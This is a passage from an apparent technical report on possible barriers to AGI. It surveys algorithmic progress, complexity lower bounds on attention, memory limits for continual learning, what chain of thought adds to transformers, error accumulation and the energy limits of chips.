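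By most of the tests in the previous section, adversarial robustness is a research problem. The known recipe falls short, scale improves robustness too slowly, and human vision shows that much better is possible. Yet the problem hasn't delayed the rest of AI. In the same 13 years, AI systems went from labelling photographs to solving open problems in mathematics. It might still block AGI if the definition includes working reliably under attack, particularly since Salvatore and colleagues expect a similar weakness in language models, where strings of gibberish can steer the output.

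### What the record leaves out

All four cases are famous, and XOR and the Winograd schemas are famous partly because confident predictions about them failed. When a barrier ends a line of research, people move on and fewer write about it. Three barriers out of four therefore can't be treated as a success rate.

Measured progress has a similar bias. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites Katja Grace's 2013 review of progress in areas such as chess and physics simulation. Grace suggested treating her estimates as optimistic, because fast-moving problems attract notice and progress is probably faster on problems with good measures. The tests for continual learning are disputed, so progress there may be slower than in areas like chess.

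The waiting times are also imprecise. The vanishing gradient problem lasted six years or 24, depending on which fix counts as the solution. "Solved" also covers very different outcomes. A three-unit network computes XOR perfectly, whereas systems passed the Winograd schema test and its designers decided it had measured the wrong thing.

A single case can still refute a general rule, and adversarial examples are a counterexample to the idea that scale eventually solves everything.

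### Where measured progress came from

Studies of training efficiency cover the ordinary improvements that histories leave out. They measure how much less computing power a new method needs to reach the same performance, so a method that needs a tenth as much is a 10× gain. In a widely used 2024 estimate, Anson Ho and colleagues put the total gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000×.

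Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for that number by measuring individual improvements. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured the effect. Most improvements gave a gain of less than 2×. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over an LSTM predicted 21.7×, but the improvements together gave only 7.9×.

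The rest of the gain appeared when the researchers varied the scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9× to 29× within the range of their experiments. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets of about 10²² operations, the advantage of an early transformer alone came to 352×. Correcting the rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more data contributed another 3.7×, and all the remaining changes contributed 2.6×. Together, these multiply to roughly 3,360×, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

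Because gains multiply, the researchers compared them by their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain, and the transformer and the corrected rule together account for 88%. This supports the view that progress depends on a few large ideas, but those ideas needed scale to have their full effect. If training budgets had stayed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might have been only about 20×.

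The 352× figure is an extrapolation, however. The research group Epoch AI points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the researchers had to extend their curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two large changes kept their majority share when they varied the estimated difference between the curves by 25% either way. This supports their finding but can't rule out a curve that bends at larger scales.

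*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that scale might matter even more than this. Gundlach and colleagues assigned a fixed gain of 2× to mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token. Forethought cites two other studies that put the gain at 7× and 20×, and both found that it grew with scale.

The largest omission in Gundlach and colleagues' study is data, on which they ran no experiments. Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of yearly model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12.0× and better recipes improved it 3.7×. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the transformer was already in use by 2019, when Patel and Han's comparison begins. Patel and Han also doubt that efficiency is the right measure of work on model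 design, and argue that such work mainly contributed by making larger training runs possible. Better filtering of web text is closer to engineering than to a conceptual breakthrough, though its benefits may shrink in larger models.

Most of the improvement in the leading models has come from scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Computing power explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The training computation of the top model rose by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency by a factor of 7.5. The data end only about six months after the first reasoning models appeared, so they provide little evidence about gains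 from reasoning. An August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer.

Major breakthroughs are still rare. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) counts three in 14 years: the image-recognition network AlexNet, the transformer and large language models. After each one, researchers used up the resulting ideas faster than before, which the paper attributes to crowding into the same approach. If so, the success of language models may be drawing researchers away from approaches that would solve the problems language models handle badly.

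Dependence on scale also makes it harder to show that a barrier is a research problem. An idea that helps a full-size model as much as hundreds of times more computing power may help only modestly in a small experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some ideas might even make small models worse. A claim that no known method would work is therefore weak if researchers have tried the candidates only on small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding but offers another reason for it. Researchers may have developed methods that work well at large scale because they expected budgets to keep growing. With fixed budgets they might have looked for different methods, and the historical record can't show what they would have found.

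## What theory proves about long contexts and lifelong memory

Context handling and continual learning are both partly storage problems, so mathematicians can prove limits on them. Some proofs establish a minimum amount of computation for reading long texts, and others establish a minimum amount of memory for learning many tasks in a row. Several of the best-known results about long texts depend on a hypothesis that was disproved in October 2026.

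### How attention works and what it costs

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. For every token, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key what it can be found by, and the value what it passes on. To update token i, the network takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token j, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. It then computes:

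output_i = Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j / √d) v_j ÷ Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key. The exponential makes every weight positive and exaggerates differences between scores. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the weights add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. If there are only two tokens, and their scores after dividing by √d are 2 and 0, their weights are 88% and 12%. In the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase, weights like these could let "it" draw most of its new content from "trophy".

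Self-attention scores every token against every other, so n tokens need about n² scores. A thousand tokens make a million pairs, and a million tokens make a trillion. Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) find in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* that each step, from the scores to the final average, takes time proportional to n². Language models score each token only against earlier ones, which halves the count, but it still grows in proportion to n².

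Attention takes more computation per token as the context grows, while the rest of the network takes the same amount, so attention accounts for little of the total in short texts. In a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, each with 64 query heads of dimension 128, attention takes as much computation as everything else combined once a token has about 53,000 others before it. After a million tokens, it takes about 19 times as much.

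Storage grows more slowly, in proportion to n, but it is expensive too. A model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new one. Many models save space by letting several sets of queries share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes up:

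80 × 8 × 128 × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

That is about 328 KB per token, or 328 GB for a million tokens, which is more than four Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each can hold. An assistant that read and wrote a million tokens every working day would accumulate about 82 terabytes of keys and values in a year, while the text itself would fit in about one gigabyte. This is a good reason for a harness to save the text and have the model reread the relevant parts.

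### Proofs that attention needs quadratic time

The proofs that no algorithm can compute attention's output without scoring every pair are conditional lower bounds. They show that a fast algorithm for attention would also solve another problem in less time than that problem seems to need.

The starting point is k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause specifies values for up to k variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its specified value. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that even 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially in n. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that for every ε above 0 there is a k for which k-SAT takes at least about 2^((1−ε)n) steps, which means that for large k no algorithm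 does much better than trying every assignment.

The reduction from SAT to attention begins by splitting the variables into two halves and listing every assignment of each half. A formula with 40 variables gives two lists, each with 2²⁰ (about a million) half-assignments. Each half-assignment becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the half-assignment satisfies that clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two half-assignments together satisfy the formula exactly when no clause has a 1 in both vectors, meaning the vectors' dot product is zero. Finding such a pair is the orthogonal vectors problem. Checking all pairs takes about a trillion steps, the same as trying all 2⁴⁰ assignments, so an algorithm that found the pair in much less than quadratic time would violate SETH.

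Attention can find such a pair. After some changes to the vectors, Keles and colleagues ask whether any pair has a dot product of at least t. In their simplest version, they use one list as queries and the other as keys, set every value to 1, multiply the scores by a constant C and leave out the final division. If no pair reaches t, each output is at most n × e^(C(t−1)). If some pair does, at least one output is e^(Ct) or more. Choosing C = 2 ln n makes the second bound n times the first, so the size of the largest output shows whether such a pair exists.

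Keles and colleagues extend this to ordinary attention with the division, whether computed exactly or with any relative error below 100%. Their proof needs d to grow faster than log n. Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, found that the size of the entries in the queries, keys and values also matters. When d grows like log n and the entries stay well below √(log n), attention takes close to linear time, with an error that shrinks as n grows. Once the entries reach the order of √(log n), the same accuracy takes nearly quadratic time if SETH is true. Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues report in *Support Basis* that real models rarely have entries small enough for the fast case, so it isn't much use. In September 2026, *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* showed that under SETH even very rough approximations take nearly quadratic time at about the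 same dimension and entry size.

### The refuted hypotheses

SETH is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves k-SAT in subexponential time for every fixed k, and Anthropic posted another within a day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that an internal Claude model discovered its result, which has also been formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

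2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. That refutes both ETH and SETH.

Three weeks earlier, two other standard hypotheses had been refuted. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Computer scientists had assumed that these problems need about n² and n³ steps, and had used that assumption to derive lower bounds for many others. Josh Alman, who co-wrote the attention bound, and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), using algorithms that an Anthropic model had found. By mid-November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had presented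 a different, simpler algorithm for 3SUM, which also refuted a related hypothesis about sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) notes that the old reductions are still correct, but that a reduction from 3SUM is no longer evidence that a problem is hard.

The attention bounds are more secure than that, because most of them don't require SETH itself. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, point out that Alman and Song's proof goes through the orthogonal vectors problem, as Keles and colleagues' does, so it holds if that problem takes nearly quadratic time. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast algorithm for SAT, but the reverse doesn't follow, so the new SAT algorithms don't refute this orthogonal vectors hypothesis.

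They do remove the main reason for believing it. Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on an older, weaker hypothesis about SAT, which preserves many of the results built on ETH with slightly smaller exponents. It can't support a quadratic bound on attention, because it allows the kind of speed-up that a fast orthogonal vectors algorithm would give. They also mention a still-open hypothesis about formulas with clauses of any length. Splitting the variables works for those formulas too, so that hypothesis would support a quadratic bound for longer vectors. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from a new hypothesis that few people have had time to attack. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) proves that orthogonal vectors is hard without relying on a hypothesis, but only for circuits with a fixed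 number of layers.

I would not put much weight on any of these replacements as proof of a permanent barrier.

 The 3SUM hypothesis had supported lower bounds since the 1990s before a model broke it.

None of this reduces the computation that attention requires, however. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that a family of similar algorithms gains nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. A context of a million tokens corresponds to a formula with 40 variables. The improvement for 3SUM is just as far from practical use, since n² does not reach twice n^1.9992 until n is 2^1250.

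The bounds also assume that d grows with n, whereas d is fixed in real models. Huang and Chen give an algorithm for fixed d whose exponent is 2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1). In two or three dimensions that is nearly linear. At d = 128 the exponent is 1.97, which would save about a third of the work on a million tokens if the algorithm had no overheads, but its overheads are large. So quadratic time looks hard to avoid for exact attention, even if the hypotheses are false. Long contexts are still possible with enough computation, and the limit applies only to systems that compute exact attention or something close to it.

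### What cheaper designs give up

Attention usually gives most of its weight to the highest-scoring tokens. If a token scores 20 below the best one, its weight is at most e^−20, or about two billionths, and a million such tokens together get at most about 0.2%. A model could ignore these tokens if it could identify them in advance.

Sparse attention tries to pick out the tokens that matter. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in September 2025, a lightweight scoring step selects, for example, 2,048 tokens from a context of 128,000, and full attention runs only on those. The scoring step still compares every pair of tokens, so the amount of computation remains quadratic in context length, but each comparison requires much less computation. Ding (2026) reports in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* that this method cut the cost of long contexts by more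 than half, and that most major developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have adopted something similar.

Ding also proves a limit that doesn't depend on a hypothesis, using a lookup task. The input is a table of N random bits followed by several blocks of bits. Each block gives one binary digit of an address, depending on whether it contains an odd or even number of ones, and the answer is the table entry at that address. A model has to combine information from the whole context before it can find the entry. Full attention can solve the task perfectly in two layers. A sparse model with L layers, in which each token selects k others, does barely better than guessing if k is well below N^(1/(L−1)).

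The theorem gives little support to Ding's suggestion that this may help explain why open-weight models had fallen about six months behind the best closed ones by late 2026, up from three months a year earlier. Ding's matching construction solves the task whenever k^(L−1) is at least N. With k = 2,048 and a table of a million bits, three layers are enough, and large language models have dozens. Differences in computing power and training data, which Ding accepts as contributing causes, are more likely explanations.

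A more radical design replaces the growing store of keys and values with a state of fixed size, which the network updates as it reads. The LSTM and newer state-space models such as Mamba work this way. Reading time grows in proportion to n, and memory stays constant. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Samy Jelassi and colleagues used a counting argument to prove that such a model can't copy arbitrarily long text. A state of b bits has 2^b possible settings, while a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ texts of length n. Once the model has finished reading, its output depends only on the state, so it can reproduce at most 2^b of those texts, and its chance of copying a random one correctly is at most 2^b/Vⁿ.

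Unlike the bounds on attention, this bound doesn't depend on assumptions about computation, so no new algorithm can overturn it. The limit is also quite high. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, so a 10 MB state could in principle hold 4.8 million random tokens. In the 80-layer model above, the keys and values for that many tokens would take up 1.6 terabytes. Trained models fall far short of the limit, and in Jelassi and colleagues' experiments, transformers were much better than state-space models at copying and at looking up numbers in a phone book.

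Hybrid designs combine the two. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists many of them, including Jamba, which mixes state-space layers with attention layers. If 20 of the 80 layers kept full attention, a million tokens would need 82 GB instead of 328 GB, and the model could still look up exact words, but memory would still grow in proportion to context length. Samba pairs Mamba with attention over a sliding window of recent tokens. Its computation grows linearly with context length, but anything outside the window is kept only in the fixed-size state, so the copying limit applies to it again. Other hybrids store a token's key and value only if the token was surprising. Zhoubian and colleagues name delayed relevance as a risk of such methods, since a detail may look unimportant until much later.

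A harness avoids the copying limit by saving the text to a file. The system's total memory then grows with the text, and copying the file takes one command.

### Learning many tasks in sequence

Continual learning adds the difficulty of changing a system without damaging what it already knows. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (2020), Jeremias Knoblauch, Hisham Husain and Tom Diethe studied a learner that is given tasks one at a time and must not forget any of them.

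For each task, only some settings of the weights are good enough. To avoid forgetting, the learner has to find a setting that is good enough for every task so far. An optimal learner needs perfect memory in the sense that it must keep track of all such settings, because the next task may rule out some of them and any of the others might be needed.

Finding a suitable setting of the weights can also be very hard. Suppose each task is one clause of a SAT formula and the weights stand for its variables. A setting that works for every task then satisfies the whole formula. SAT is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. The algorithms of October 2026 are still far slower than polynomial time, so they don't overturn this result.

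Xi Chen, Christos Papadimitriou and Binghui Peng studied a less demanding problem in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (2022), in which the learner only has to be approximately right on each task and may represent what it has learned in any form. They proved that a learner that sees the tasks once, in order, still needs memory that grows in proportion to the number of tasks in the worst case, which is no better than keeping a separate model for each task.

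Storage that grows in proportion to the number of tasks may still be practical. If each task needed 10 MB of notes or extra weights, ten thousand tasks would need 100 GB, less than the 70-billion-weight model itself. The proof is a more serious problem for any plan to fit a lifetime of unrelated skills into a fixed set of weights.

Chen and colleagues also show that a learner can avoid their bound by going through the whole sequence of tasks several times. The number of passes grows only logarithmically, and the memory required scales much better. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that their result explains why methods that store and replay old examples tend to do better than methods that only restrict changes to the weights. Both results support keeping old material and returning to it.

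### Ordinary tasks and human limits

Most of these proofs concern the worst case. Ding's bound and the copying limit also cover the average case, but only for random bits or random text. Ordinary text is much more predictable. If a model's prediction error on a text averages 3 bits per token, the text needs about 3 bits of storage per token instead of 17, and the 10 MB state could hold nearly 27 million tokens. The orthogonal vectors problem is hard because there is no way to tell from a vector where to look for its match. A contract or a code library has headings, names and cross-references, so a search can skip most of it.

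Real-world tasks also overlap, whereas the lower bound on memory comes from tasks designed to share as little as possible. Someone who has learned French, for example, has already learned part of Spanish. NP-hardness is a poor guide to practice in this area. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that training even a three-unit neural network is NP-complete in the worst case, yet developers routinely train networks with billions of weights.

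The same mathematical limits apply to people. A million tokens is roughly 780,000 words, which would take about 52 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and no reader compares every word with every other. The copying limit applies to brains because they are finite, and few people could repeat even one page after a single reading. People also forget skills they don't use. An AGI that only has to match people therefore needs neither perfect retention nor exact attention over a lifetime of text.

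People manage by writing things down, looking them up and revising, which are the methods the theory supports. A doctor who has forgotten the details of a rare disease can relearn them in an evening, far faster than she first learned them. These proofs don't rule out building a machine that does the same, but they don't show how to do it.

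## What theory proves about step-by-step reasoning

Theorists have proved strict limits on what a language model can work out if it answers at once. They have also proved that most of those limits disappear if the model first writes out its intermediate steps.

### What a model can work out in one pass

A transformer produces each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, but the layers run one after another. A longer question therefore gets more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. A model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of work per token whether the question has ten parts or ten thousand.

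In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal turned this into a theorem about circuits. A circuit is a network of gates that each output 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if any input is 1, and a majority gate if more than half its inputs are 1. A NOT gate reverses its input. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that doesn't depend on the input's length and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length.

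The proof replaces each part of a transformer with a small circuit of fixed depth. Attention is the hardest part to replace because it averages over all n tokens, but majority gates can add n numbers in a fixed number of rounds. The number of layers is also fixed, so the whole circuit has a fixed depth, and everything a transformer can compute in one pass is in TC⁰. The theorem allows the precision of the network's numbers to grow only slowly with input length. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, extended it to far greater precision than any real network uses.

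A fixed depth is enough for many tasks, such as multiplying long numbers, sorting a list or deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. It is probably not enough for following a long sequence of rearrangements. Take five objects in a row and three moves:

- start: A B C D E
- swap the first two: B A C D E
- swap the second and third: B C A D E
- move the last one to the front: E B C A D

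The same moves in reverse order give B E A C D, so counting how often each move occurs doesn't give the answer. Theorists widely believe that no TC⁰ circuit can follow arbitrarily long sequences of moves on five objects, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.

According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nobody has proved that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If the two classes were equal, circuits of fixed depth could solve every problem in P. Merrill and Sabharwal list tasks that a transformer can't solve perfectly in one pass, including solving systems of linear equations and planning a sequence of actions,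 but most of the list depends on unproven assumptions that complexity classes like these differ.

The result for rearrangements needs no assumption if the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real models do. Li and colleagues proved that such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates, and the five-object task is outside AC⁰.

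All these limits concern inputs that grow without bound while the number of layers stays fixed, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may still solve short cases easily. In the five-object task, a "short" case could be a million moves long. A network can replace the first two moves with one rearrangement that has the same effect, do the same for the third and fourth, and so on, halving the number of moves in each round. A thousand moves take 10 rounds and a million take 20. If each round needed no more than four layers, an 80-layer model would be deep enough for a million moves.

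Other tasks have no known shortcut like this. One is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a large N, and repeat. Mathematicians know of no quick way to get the thousandth result without working through the earlier ones, unless they know the factors of N.

### What writing out the steps adds

With a chain of thought, the model runs all its layers again after each token, with that token added to the input. In the five-object task, the model can write down the arrangement after each move. Each step then needs only the latest arrangement and the next move, so the model can track a thousand moves by taking one easy step per move.

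Li and colleagues proved a general version of this. A transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, because it can work out the gates one at a time and write down each result. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers with polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P. Their proof simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find out which symbol the machine is reading, the transformer uses attention to add up all the moves to get the current position, find the last time the machine was there, and look up what it wrote.

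How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length:

| Steps written for an input of n tokens | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Also any task that means tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the five-object task |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Everything in P |

Very short chains add so little because a circuit can try all of them at once. Suppose the model writes 20 tokens, each chosen from two options. There are about a million possible chains, so a circuit can include a separate section for each, check in parallel which chain the model would have written, and output that chain's answer. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a proof along these lines in which the checking adds only two layers of gates. With a thousand tokens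 there would be 2^1000 chains, too many to try.

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on four tasks. One was addition with remainders, which is in TC⁰, and the others were composing rearrangements, repeated squaring and working out the output of a circuit, which theorists believe are outside it. Without a chain of thought, the models needed many layers for the three harder tasks or failed at them completely, but with one, they succeeded with a few layers. However, the researchers knew the right steps and could put them in the training data. Nobody has those steps for an open research question, so training has to discover them by rewarding attempts that reach a good result, and the theorems don't establish how often that works.

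Step-by-step reasoning may also take too long. Merrill and Sabharwal consider polynomially many passes through a large model likely to be intractable in practice. For example, their construction takes about n² steps to decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links, where n is the length of the network's description. If the description is 10,000 tokens long, that means 100 million steps, or about 12 days at 100 tokens a second. An ordinary program would take a fraction of a second, so a model that can write and run code doesn't need to do the whole search by reasoning.

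### Looped and recurrent models

A model can also add steps without writing them out. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, and keeps its intermediate results as lists of numbers instead of words. Researchers call this latent thought.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites two results in favour of looped transformers. They can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can in the same number of rounds, and when both are limited to about log n rounds, they can do strictly more. The second result fits the five-object task. Each loop updates every position in the text at once, so about ten loops could combine a thousand moves by repeatedly merging pairs, while writing ten tokens would add only ten positions.

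Recurrent layers do some of the sequential computation as they update their stored state. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that combining one such layer type, DeltaNet, with attention can shorten the chain of thought a task needs. The two results are not quite comparable, because the limit on transformers is for standard attention and the hybrid uses a restricted variant.

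Adding sequential steps slows training. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as parallel as a transformer will have similar limits, and this parallelism is what makes training on trillions of tokens practical. Looping gives up some of that parallelism. Chain of thought partly avoids the trade-off, because the network can process all the steps at once when they are already in the training text. It has to go one token at a time only when it writes its own steps.

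None of these designs extends what a transformer with enough written steps can compute in polynomial time. They could do the same reasoning in fewer steps or with less computation.

### The proofs of late 2026

The proofs that AI systems produced in October and November 2026 settled many old questions about computation, but they settled none of the assumptions behind the limits on transformers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) indexes OpenAI's October results, and none of the titles in the index mentions a proof that separates TC⁰ from a larger class.

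The closest result in spirit is VP ≠ VNP. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs within hours of each other in late November, both checked in Lean. The proofs show that a circuit that only adds and multiplies needs more than a polynomial number of operations to compute the permanent of a table of numbers, which is the determinant without the minus signs.

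TC⁰ circuits work on the individual bits of a number, which may make them much more powerful than circuits limited to addition and multiplication. Lance Fortnow's 2026 post *VP ≠ VNP*, on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the result therefore doesn't imply the corresponding separation for ordinary circuits, and that it supplies no technique for proving one. One-pass transformers don't require the result, because Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent is outside the strictest version of TC⁰, and Chiang's theorem puts these transformers inside that version.

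Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper shows that a chain of about n steps isn't enough to recognise every context-free language, a family of nested structures that includes balanced brackets, assuming no computer can do so in roughly n² time. The fastest known method relies on matrix multiplication. Many theorists expected multiplying two n-by-n matrices to take only about n² operations, which would have all but refuted the assumption. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI instead proved the exponent is exactly 9/4. The assumption survives but remains unproven, because there may be a faster method that doesn't multiply matrices.

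The biggest open question is whether P equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off, but Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime. Such a proof would show that no transformer with polynomially many steps can solve every case of SAT. It would not separate TC⁰ from P, and it wouldn't establish a barrier to AGI, since nobody expects people to solve every case either.

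### Whether errors accumulate

A model that is able to take the right steps can still make a mistake in one of them. Yann LeCun has argued that this makes long answers unreliable for any system that generates one token after another. If each step goes wrong with probability e, the chance that n steps are all correct is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. To keep a 50% chance of success on a task ten times as long, the model has to make about a tenth as many errors per step.

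The formula assumes that errors are independent, which they may not be. For example, a model might misread one question in a hundred and get every step of it wrong, but make no other errors. Its accuracy per step would also be 99%, but it would answer 99% of questions correctly, however long they are.

The formula also assumes that one error permanently ruins the answer. The usual reply to LeCun is that a system can detect and repair errors. Suppose each step independently has a 1% chance of failing, and a reliable check is available after every 100 steps. The model needs an average of 2.7 attempts to get each set of 100 steps right, so a 1,000-step task takes about 2,700 steps. With a check only at the end, the model would need about 23,000 attempts at the whole task, or 23 million steps.

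Repairs can also work without scheduled checks. If a model introduces an error at 1% of steps, and has a 10% chance at each later step of finding and fixing it, the chance that the work is correct at any given moment levels off at about 91%. But if one error in ten is impossible to find, the model makes a permanent error at 0.1% of steps, and the chance of avoiding them all falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. LeCun's formula therefore holds only for errors that nobody can find or undo.

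Mathematical proofs are a hard test of step-by-step reasoning because a single false step can make a proof worthless. Models have still produced long proofs that hold up, with Lean checking every step. OpenAI was more cautious about results without such a check, warning in its notes on the October manuscripts, quoted in Fortnow's index, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

A model can also check its work by rereading it, but this helps less when errors are related, because a model that misunderstood the question may misunderstand it again. Running a program or testing a prediction against new data provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's first interpretation. An agent may also notice a mistake on the next step but be unable to undo it, for example after deleting the only copy of a file or paying the wrong supplier.

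## Energy efficiency, from physical limits to measured use

Every step of reasoning that a model writes out uses electricity. Whether energy is a barrier to AGI depends on whether efficient AI is physically possible, how far computers are from the brain's efficiency, and whether AGI needs to approach it.

### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 that erasing information must produce heat. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. Its entropy, a measure of how many states it might be in, is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Resetting the cell to 0 leaves only one possible state, so its entropy falls to zero. Under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, they gain it as heat:

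E ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. In 2012 physicists measured the heat from erasing a single bit, stored as the position of a tiny bead in a laser trap. The heat approached this minimum as they erased the bit more slowly.

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, so each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 240 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, but the comparison is misleading because an operation involves much more than erasing one bit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes a circuit of about 300 transistors, and two 16-bit numbers about 4,800. A real chip also needs circuits for control and other arithmetic,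 and the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Random thermal motion could also easily flip a bit stored with only kT ln 2 of energy, so reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times as much.

Moving data also uses a lot of energy, because sending a signal means charging a wire. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading one bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules. At that rate, fetching a 16-bit number takes over a hundred times as much energy as the H100 uses for an average operation. The chip is therefore efficient only when it uses each number many times after fetching it.

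### How much better conventional chips can get

Ho and colleagues added up the minimum energy needed to switch transistors and charge wires. Their central estimate of the limit for conventional chips is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. The energy needed for multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the equivalent limit for 16-bit numbers is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's figure. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's figure.

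Even at the central estimate, a 4-bit operation would use about 74,000 times the Landauer limit. Conventional chips would therefore stop improving long before they reached it. Lowering the voltage saves energy, since the energy needed to charge a wire falls with the square of the voltage, but at very low voltages leakage current cancels the savings.

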